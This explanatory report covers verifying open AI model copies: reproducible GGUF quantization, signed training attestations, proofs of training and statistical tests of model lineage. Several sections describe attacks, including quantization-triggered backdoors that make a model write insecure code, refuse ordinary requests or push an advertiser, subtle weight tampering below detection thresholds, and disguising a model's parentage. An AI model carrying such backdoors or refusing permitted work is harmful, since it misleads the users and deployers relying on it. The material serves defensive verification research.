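Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. A four-bit copy stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code. The quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and stores two more numbers for each block: a minimum, which is the value of code 0, and a scale, which is the distance from one code to the next. Whoever runs the model gets back an approximation of each weight:

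restored weight = code × scale + minimum

Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.30 to 0.30. Fifteen steps cover a range of 0.60, so the scale is 0.04.

| Original weight | (Weight − minimum) / scale | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.11 | 4.75 | 5 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 9.25 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 0.17 | 11.75 | 12 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 15 | 0.30 |

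The most widely used GGUF formats, the k-quants, are more elaborate. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. In the four-bit version, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32, groups eight blocks together, and compresses their scales and minimums too. It tries slightly different scales instead of simply taking the lowest and highest weights as the ends of the range, and keeps the scale that gives the smallest total error, counting some weights as more important than others.

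Compressing a model with 7 billion weights to four bits per weight reduces it from 13 gigabytes to 3.9, according to Debian's copy of the documentation for llama.cpp, a free program that makes and runs GGUF files. A model needs about as much memory as it takes up on disk, so the compressed copy fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, but the original often doesn't.

### Who makes the copies

According to Egashira and colleagues, making a k-quant takes more computing than simple rounding, so a third party commonly does it once and uploads the result for everyone else. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face. LM Studio's community account alone had 16.4%. Some developers quantize their own models. IBM, for example, converts and quantizes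 its Granite models with an automated process described in its *gguf*.

Several publishers usually offer quantized copies of a popular model. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model in the same quantized format, and in 724 of those they shared no identical files.

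The differences are often small. Wang and Buyya closely compared 42 pairs of such files, all from models with at most about a billion weights. In 23 pairs, the publishers had made different choices about calibration, the step that decides which weights are important. Even in a typical pair of these, about 81% of the bytes that could be aligned were equal, but the unequal bytes were scattered so widely that nearly every one-megabyte piece differed. Two legitimate copies of Tern would therefore almost certainly have different hashes, so a mismatch between them would not be evidence of tampering.

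A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor while quantizing and still produce a valid signature, so the signature doesn't prove that the copy was made faithfully from the original. To check that, somebody has to repeat the volunteer's steps on the developer's weights and compare the results.

### How Debian rebuilds its software

Debian has the same problem with ordinary programs. Anyone can read the source code, but most people install ready-made packages that someone else compiled from it. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the package bit for bit. Debian records the environment of each build in a file. Computers called rebuilders use it to repeat the build and compare their result with the package Debian distributes.

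Levsen (2026) reported in *reproduce.debian.net* in May that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release came out identical. Timestamps caused the most failures, because many build tools write the current time into their output. On May 10, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps out of the next release any new package that can't be reproduced and any existing package that has stopped being reproducible. Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

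This took a long time. Levsen has worked on it since 2014, and in 2017 Debian's policy was only that packages *should* be reproducible. Levsen also points out that an exact rebuild of insecure software is still insecure.

### None of 198

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai ask how many GGUF files could pass a check like Debian's. They describe quantization as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

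Q is the quantized file and T is the transformation. The other letters are its inputs.

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| W | The full-precision weights |
| θ | The recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets |
| C | The calibration data, a file of statistics about which weights matter most |
| M | Everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template |
| E | The environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings |

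Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of files that an outsider can re-derive bit for bit. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that held no GGUF weights. They picked one file from each of the other 198 and checked whether the publisher had disclosed the source weights, the version of the quantizing program, the calibration data and the environment. None had disclosed all four, so the rate was 0 out of 198.

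This result is weaker than it sounds because the GGUF format has no field for the environment, so a publisher could have passed only by describing it elsewhere. Liu and Tsai searched the model cards and found that 19 gave the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. They rebuilt only a handful of models, so the zero reflects missing records and isn't comparable to Debian's 97.2%, which comes from actual rebuilds.

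The other inputs are often available. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could get both the full-precision weights and any calibration data. This count is generous, because a fine-tuned model qualifies if the weights of its parent model are available. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111. An outsider can also guess the environment and check whether the hashes match. At least three of the 198 files can be re-derived this way, but nobody has measured how many more can be.

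### Two missing details

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by bartowski, a well-known volunteer quantizer. These files should have been easier than most to rebuild, because bartowski publishes the full-precision files and calibration data and names the version of llama.cpp. Using only what the model cards disclosed, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight files.

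The first missing detail was how many bits each part of the model gets. The label Q4_K_M means roughly "four bits, medium", but some parts get more bits than others, and bartowski had changed the standard allocation. In the three newer models, between 75 and 100 tensors (blocks of weights) had a different format from the one llama.cpp would have used. Anyone can read the allocation from the finished file, but the label on the card isn't enough to recreate it.

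The second was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which lets the processor do a multiplication and an addition in one step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. In two steps, it rounds 5.6088 to 5.61 and then gets 0.01. In one step, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. Real processors keep more digits, but the search for the best scale can still produce a slightly different scale. In the example block, a weight of 0.08 would lie halfway between codes 9 and 10. It becomes a 9 with a scale of 0.0400001 and a 10 with a scale of 0.0399999.

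The table gives the number of tensors that matched bartowski's files exactly. The PC had an x86 processor, the usual type in desktop computers, and the Mac had an Apple M4. The PC's default build already had contraction off where it mattered for the newer models, so it needed only the recipe.

| Model and format | Tensors in the file | PC, model card only | PC, with recipe | Mac, with recipe | Mac, with recipe and contraction off |
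|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, four-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, eight-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, four-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, eight-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, four-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, eight-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
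| Qwen2.5-7B, eight-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched on the PC and five on the Mac. Two of the Mac's three mismatches were near misses, caused by blocks that contained only zeros. The two processors wrote different codes for these blocks, although both sets of codes stand for zero. The four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B matched on neither machine. It was produced by an older version of llama.cpp, whose compiled code depended on the exact processor it was built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file.

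They compared only the weights in these tests, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's disk into the GGUF metadata. A hash of the whole file would therefore differ for a trivial reason. A tool could strip out the path, as with Debian's timestamps, but not the effects of contraction, which are in the weights.

A program called ggufpacker could already re-derive some GGUF files across machines, and its developer traced the differences to contraction before Liu and Tsai did. In July 2026 the developer proposed that llama.cpp turn contraction off for quantization. Liu and Tsai tested the change on a recent version, with a model of 1.5 billion weights in four formats. The PC and the Mac produced different files in three of the formats by default, but matching files in all four with contraction off. The model's average error in predicting text rose by 0.06%, too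 little to distinguish from chance. The proposal was still open in September.

### Calibration data that came out differently

The rebuilds used bartowski's own calibration file. To make such a file, a quantizer runs the model on a sample of text and records which weights have the most influence. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the file for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same text, model and version of llama.cpp. The new file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%.

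When Liu and Tsai quantized the model again with their own calibration file, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. Turning contraction off didn't help, and the PC and the Mac also produced different results. The original may have come from a GPU, which they didn't test. For now, a volunteer who wants others to be able to check a copy has to publish the calibration file itself and record its hash.

Publishing the file doesn't prove it is harmless. A dishonest volunteer could choose calibration data that pushes the rounding in a bad direction, and anyone who used the same data would reproduce the bad file exactly.

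### Whether a near match is good enough

If legitimate rebuilds can differ, a recipient might accept a copy that is almost the same. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through, measuring each weight's change in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. Turning contraction on or off changed about 0.22% of the weights in a four-bit model, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a code up or down by one typically changed the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. A program can therefore count the weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

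When Liu and Tsai knew which two environments had produced the files, this test reliably caught random tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights. When they had to allow for five different pairs of environments, that limit rose to about 0.2%. In a model of 1.5 billion weights, around two million could then be changed without being reliably caught.

A careful attacker needs to alter far fewer numbers. In one experiment, researchers altered only those that represent a single word and kept every change below the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the changes. A similar attempt to change the answer to two plus two failed, so the method has limits, but the first result shows that a near match can hide a deliberate change.

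Another shortcut is to rebuild a random sample of the file. If someone has altered m of a file's N groups of weights, and the recipient checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered group is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million groups of 256. If 100 of them are bad, the recipient has to check around 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is bad, they have to check 95% of the file. They also need to download all the original weights to confirm the developer's hash, so they might as well rebuild everything.

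### A manifest for quantizers

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs as well as the output. For the volunteer's copy of Tern, the manifest would contain the hash of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the hash of the calibration file, the other components and the environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a public log, so ordinary users could look up the result without rebuilding the file themselves. If every honest rebuild gives the same file, one honest rebuilder can expose a false copy. None of the existing signing and record-keeping formats they examined, including a draft internet standard for model records, requires both the calibration data and enough detail about the environment.

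Volunteers usually convert a developer's safetensors files to a full-precision GGUF file, then quantize that file. The developer's signature covers the safetensors files, so the rebuilder has to repeat the conversion as well as the quantization. Liu and Tsai managed this for the one model they tried.

The technical changes are modest, since llama.cpp would only have to turn off contraction and GGUF would need a few more fields. This kind of quantization also runs on an ordinary processor, so rebuilders wouldn't need GPUs. It is less clear who would run the rebuilders. Debian's serve one project with a common policy, whereas anyone can upload a GGUF file and nobody can make them fill in a manifest. A hub could rebuild the files itself and mark the copies that match, or developers could make their own quantized files, as IBM does, and sign them directly. Neither option would help much with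 the many files already online, since their publishers may no longer know which environment they used.

Some other quantization methods run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest having secure hardware attest that a particular program ran on particular inputs.

### When honest quantization produces a bad model

Re-derivation can catch a dishonest quantizer, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Rounding turns many different full-precision models into the same quantized one. In the example block, every weight between 0.04 and 0.08 becomes code 9. Someone who controls the original weights can exploit this to make a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after an honest volunteer quantizes it.

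Egashira and colleagues showed that this works on k-quants. They altered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in three ways and measured its behaviour before and after four-bit quantization.

| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security flaw found | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
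| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the first altered model looked safer than the original, which might have made it more attractive to download. Quantized to four bits, it scored almost as well as the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (64.6% against 65.9%), but worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions (43.1% against 52.3%). The attacker doesn't need to know which format people will choose, because a single altered model worked against nine formats at once, though usually less strongly. The attack takes some skill. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a much smaller model in a preliminary test and didn't get it to work.

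If Tern's developer did this, every check in this section would pass. The developer's signature would be valid, the volunteer would have followed the recipe, and each rebuilder would get an identical harmful file. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the attack depends on people testing the full-precision model before quantizing it.

Defences exist, but they can conflict with re-derivation. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing could remove the bad behaviour. The right amount depended on the model, and too much made the model worse. The noise also changes the quantized file, so a rebuild would not match it unless the manifest recorded the exact noise.

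*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a small separate correction. The method runs harmless text through the quantized model, finds where its calculations differ most from the full-precision ones, and restores those parts, without requiring knowledge of what the attacker did. In one test on a model with 3 billion weights, quantization made the model comply with 82% of harmful requests, and the correction reduced this to zero. A compact version needs about 3.2% more memory. A recipient could still re-derive the quantized weights and would have to check only the correction separately. The method assumes that the full-precision model is sound, so it can't remove a backdoor that is also active there.

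A simpler precaution is for the bank to run its safety tests on the exact quantized file it plans to use. If it later switches from a six-bit copy to a four-bit one, it should run the tests again, because an attacker may have targeted only one of the two.

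## Signed records of how a model was trained

An outsider can check a quantized copy by repeating the quantization, but repeating the training of a large model would cost about as much as the original run. It also wouldn't produce an identical file, because small differences in hardware arithmetic change the weights slightly each time, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Most evidence about training therefore starts with an attestation by the trainer, which recipients need some way to verify.

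### What an attestation contains

An attestation has a subject, a type, a claim and a signer. Suppose the small company that trained Tern, the invented model, on insurance claims issues an attestation for the result, Tern Claims. With the hashes shortened, it might look like this:

```
Subject:  Tern Claims 1.0, hash 5e20
Type:     fine-tuning
Claim:    parent    Tern 1.0, hash 9b3f
          data      insurance claims 2025, hash c871
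          program   finetune.py, hash 04d6
          settings  3 passes over the data, random seed 17
          finished  March 14, 2026
Signer:   models@ternclaims.example
```

The hash identifies the subject, and the recipient's software uses the type to determine which fields to look for. Because the claim includes a hash of the dataset, the company can keep the data secret for now but can't later present a different dataset as the one named in the claim.

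Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that a training attestation cover the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run itself, including its start and end times and a checksum of its logs. They would write these claims in the in-toto format and sign them with Sigstore, as the model-signing tool does with its manifests.

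### How the statements form a chain

If every holder who changes the model issues an attestation, a recipient can follow the hashes back to the start. Here, the hosting company has made a quantized copy of Tern Claims.

| Attestation | Subject | Parent | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of Tern | 9b3f | None | Tern's developer |
| Fine-tuning of Tern Claims | 5e20 | 9b3f | The small company |
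| Quantization of Tern Claims | d417 | 5e20 | The hosting company |

Someone who has the quantized file computes its hash, d417, and finds the third statement, which leads to the second and then the first. If the small company never issued its statement, they can trace the file back only to 5e20. The developer's statement about Tern is still valid, but nothing connects it to the quantized file.

A complete chain can also contain a false link. The company could have started from a different model and still entered Tern's hash, because naming a parent model doesn't require permission from its developer.

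Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of five kinds of record, covering the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains hashes of the model and the hash of the previous record, so an earlier signer can't change its record undetected. If Tern's developer replaced its statement about the training data, the new statement's hash wouldn't match the one in the next record.

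The proposal has no record for fine-tuning, so Tern Claims would have no proper place in the chain. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

### Relying on the trainer's word

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF framework for ordinary software, grades how far users can rely on the record of how someone built a program. At level 1, the builder supplies a record. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of whoever started the build. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training a model to building software, treating the training code as source code and the training data as a component.

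The higher levels mainly protect a company against its own staff. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a report from October 2024 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a model's training. If an intern changed the training code, an automatic record would contain the hash of the changed code. But a dishonest company that runs its own build service can make the service sign anything.

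Tan and colleagues suggest enforcing attestations at a gate, a program that examines each outside model before a company's systems can use it. The gate checks signatures and file formats, scans for malicious code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the company also loads the model in an isolated test environment and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

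They have published the design but no results so far. They plan to test the gate on malicious files from Hugging Face, a compromised software package and backdoored models, and to measure the delays and false alarms.

This kind of gate is better at catching missing statements than false ones. Sharif's sample record for training data has fields stating that all the documents are licensed and that a screening for poisoned data flagged none. A dishonest trainer can enter the same values, sign them, and hide almost anything about the training. The signed record would at least be evidence against the trainer if the truth came out.

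### Hardware that signs which program ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed to stop anyone else, including the computer's owner, from reading or changing the program inside. The hardware hashes the program when it starts and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The program can then add the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

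To train Tern Claims this way, the company would load the training program, Tern's weights and the insurance data into the environment. The resulting attestation would record that program 04d6 ran on model 9b3f and data c871 and produced model 5e20. A recipient would no longer need to trust the company about this, but would have to trust the chip manufacturer. Somebody would also have to read the program to check that it does what its name suggests.

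The same hardware can attest which weights a server has loaded. Sharif's deployment record has a field for this evidence and introduces a key used to sign each answer along with hashes of the question and the weights. Another individual draft at the IETF describes similar receipts for AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. It doesn't cover GPU attestation, so a recipient would need separate evidence of what the GPU ran.

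The main slowdown comes from encrypting data that travels between chips. Serving a model that fits on one GPU moves little data relative to the computation, so the slowdown can be small. Training across many GPUs is harder because they constantly exchange updates and each one needs to be part of the protected system.

Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can use cheap equipment to extract keys from such environments and forge attestations. This matters more for training than for most uses, because the trainer may own the server. Renting the server from a cloud company would help, provided the company isn't working with the trainer.

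Even with perfect hardware, a dishonest trainer could hide poisoned examples in the dataset, since the attestation contains only a hash of it. The trainer could also start from a parent model that already had a backdoor, or repeat the run with different seeds and release whichever result it preferred.

### Re-running parts of the training

Choi and colleagues propose a proof of training data that doesn't need special hardware. The trainer gives a trusted verifier the dataset, the code and a series of copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints). The verifier tests whether this transcript is genuine, using a fraction of the computation that training took.

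A trainer could try to invent a transcript afterwards, for example by choosing "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished model. To prevent this, the protocol derives the run's random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training items and r is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one item changes the seed and gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

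The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, and Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on this text

where loss is a measure of the model's prediction error. In an honest transcript, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model sees the text. The verifier can test a 1% sample of the data. If a segment between two checkpoints looks suspicious, the verifier trains the model on that segment again and checks that the result lands close to the reported checkpoint. An exact match isn't necessary.

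The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any segments the verifier re-ran. They exposed a transcript that joined two separate runs and one with made-up checkpoints in the middle. They also flagged segments where the trainer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

Extra data is harder to find, because a verifier can't test for memorization of text they don't know about. When the trainer secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far and re-running the segment exposed the difference. But a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations, two of the main things a buyer would want to check training data for.

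The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. That is a serious gap for recent chatbots and agents. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat segments of the run and access to the trainer's secrets.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training on the trainer's own computer. It signs a record of every update, with fingerprints of the weights before and after and a hash of the data, and re-runs a random 1% of the updates to check them. For a model with 2 billion weights split across two GPUs, this made training at most 19% slower and took at most 11% more memory.

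In their tests, this system caught undeclared data almost every time when there was enough of it to poison a model, while the method of Choi and colleagues often missed it. But the tests spread the extra data evenly over the run. If the program repeats each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that it repeats none of k false updates is 0.99ᵏ, which is under 1% for 500 false updates, 37% for 100, and 99% for one. A trainer who put the extra data into only a few updates would therefore probably go undetected.

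The recording program also runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Its code is disguised to make it hard to copy or change, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behavior. A trainer who could forge it could sign a record of training that never took place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it carried out a computation correctly without showing them the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes commitments to both. A commitment fixes a value, as a hash does, but reveals nothing about the value.

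Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose someone claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and A × B = C = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and compare C × r with A × (B × r). Both give (63, 143). If the last entry of C had been 51, C × r would have given (63, 145), exposing the error. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the ordinary multiplication takes a billion small multiplications, while the check takes three million. Zero-knowledge systems use random checks in a similar way but apply them to the commitments, so the verifier never sees the matrices.

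Making the proof takes most of the computation. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is substantially harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it runs for a long time, involves randomness and builds each step on the last. The table uses performance figures that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected for several earlier systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, and adds a fine-tuning system from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

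| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a single example | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a text | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights |

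The largest model in these results with a proven training step has 13 billion weights. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their proof took under four seconds to check but about 800 seconds per example to produce, so proving a run of 10,000 examples would take about three months on their single GPU. In 2025, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reported that its LoRA system needed about 17 seconds per step, or 31 seconds with twice as many added weights. A laptop could check a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. The largest model in the table with a proof of training that changes all the weights has only about 10 million of them.

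The zkLLMPoT figure of 131 seconds is for a proof of how well a finished model predicts some text. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor picks the text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to the test. This takes much less work than proving every training step, but it doesn't show how the trainer made the model. Liang and colleagues also calculated the 131 seconds by adding up measurements and estimates for separate operations, without producing a complete proof for a model of that size.

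A full proof of training would rule out undeclared data within the run it covers, which sampling can't do. A dishonest trainer could still declare a poisoned dataset, and the poisoning would be harder to detect because the proof doesn't reveal the data to the verifier. ZKAudit partly deals with this by requiring the trainer to answer auditors' further questions about the committed data and weights with proofs, but the auditors would still have to think of questions that expose the poisoning.

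### Proving that an item was or was not used

An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their book. Outsiders have tried to find out with membership tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a given text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these tests can't prove it. The book's author would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the book. That would require a copy of the same model trained without it, which nobody outside the developer can make. Tests work better if the author planted marker text in the book beforehand, or if the model can be made to reproduce long passages.

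The trainer can settle the question more directly by committing to its list of training items. A Merkle tree, the structure behind Sigstore's log, lets the trainer prove that an item is on the list. If the list is in alphabetical order, the trainer can also prove that an item is absent by showing that the entries on either side of where it would appear are adjacent. For example, showing that "heron" comes directly before "kingfisher" proves that "kestrel" is not on the list, but it also reveals those two entries.

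Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid the leak by using a secret key to compute each item's position. Every item has exactly one possible position, and the trainer can prove which one it is without revealing the key. If the book's position is empty, the book isn't on the list. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds in their tests, and proving or checking a single answer took tens of microseconds.

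They suggest that a company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred images could prove it added no copyrighted ones, leaving the parent model's developer to answer questions about the parent. But the lookup works only for exact matches. If the trainer removed the page numbers from a book before committing to it, a search for the original file would correctly find no match. The book's author and the trainer would first have to agree on how to prepare the text. Liu and Sharma's system handles this better because its records let a verifier search for a fragment of the data.

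The trainer could also commit to one list and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either a proof of training or a trusted execution environment that computes the commitment from the data it uses for training.

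## Working out a model's parent from its weights

Signed training records help only if somebody made them, and many publishers on Hugging Face leave even the unsigned metadata fields empty. In August 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Among 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model, they could link only 39,942 to a known dataset. Missing parents are harder to count, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to list.

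*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses publishers' declarations to draw family trees of the models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants over five generations. A copy whose publisher hides its parent would be missing from such a tree. Some publishers have a reason to hide it, because licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, at times contrary to the parent's terms.

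When the records are missing or false, the weights themselves can be evidence.

### Whether two models started from the same random numbers

Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the weights of an existing model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this difference to test statistically whether two models are related. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the models had started from independent random weights (the null hypothesis).

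The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with thousands of these units. Each unit combines its inputs using its incoming weights and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units in a block, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's answers.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and the usual training methods treat every position alike, so its units are equally likely to end up in any order. Two independent models may both develop a unit that responds to commas, but it would be in the same position in both only by luck. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the units in the same positions.

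Suppose Tern's developer suspects that Plover, another invented model, is a fine-tuned Tern, although Plover's publisher claims to have trained it from scratch. The developer could shuffle Tern's units 99 times and compare each shuffled copy with Plover, position by position. If the real Tern is more similar to Plover than any of the 99 copies, the p-value is 1 in 100. To get a much smaller p-value this way, the developer would need far more shuffles.

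Zhu and colleagues also have a faster method, which pairs each unit with its most similar counterpart in the other model. Here is how it would work if both models had only four hidden units with two incoming weights each:

| Position in Tern | Tern's weights | Most similar unit in Plover | Its position in Plover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.8 | −0.1, 0.9 | 2 |
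| 3 | −0.7, −0.5 | −0.8, −0.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4, −0.9 | 0.3, −0.8 | 4 |

Each unit pairs with the unit at the same position in the other model. If the models were independent, all 24 possible pairings would be equally likely, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

A few units may pair up wrongly even when the models are related, so the test measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

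r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and each d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. If units 3 and 4 had swapped partners, r would be 0.8. Four of the 24 pairings score at least that high, so the p-value would be 0.17, which is weak evidence. With ten units and one such swap, only 10 of about 3.6 million pairings would score at least as high, for a p-value of about 0.000003. Llama 3.1 8B has far more units, with 14,336 hidden units in each block.

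The test then combines the p-values of all the blocks. Two blocks with a p-value of 1/24 each give a combined value of about 0.013.

A low p-value is valid if Tern's developer trained Tern in the usual way, whether or not the developer trusts Plover's publisher.

### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The table includes some of these pairs and two pairs of larger models.

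| Pair | Relationship | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B | Independent | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B and Amber | Independent | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 7B | Parent and child | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma 7B | Grandparent and grandchild | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | Independent | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu 70B | Suspected parent and child | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

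The result confirms that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. Traces of Llama 2 also remain in Llemma, even after further training on 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The test correctly found no relationship.

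### Disguised copies

Plover's publisher could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no compute and doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the test.

In most recent models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up. The model multiplies their results, so anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets in the same way. The second version pairs the two models' units twice, once by what the gate weights compute and once by what the up weights compute, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the publisher moved Tern's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, both pairings will show that rearrangement. If the models are independent, the pairings should agree only by chance.

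This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models and were almost zero for every related pair. It also works when the two models have different shapes. For example, it identified which blocks Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

To imitate someone determined to hide a model's parent, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned Llama 2 and replaced the hidden units of one block at a time with newly trained ones. The test still detected the relationship. They can't rule out that other changes would hide it, since nobody can list every change that leaves a model's answers the same.

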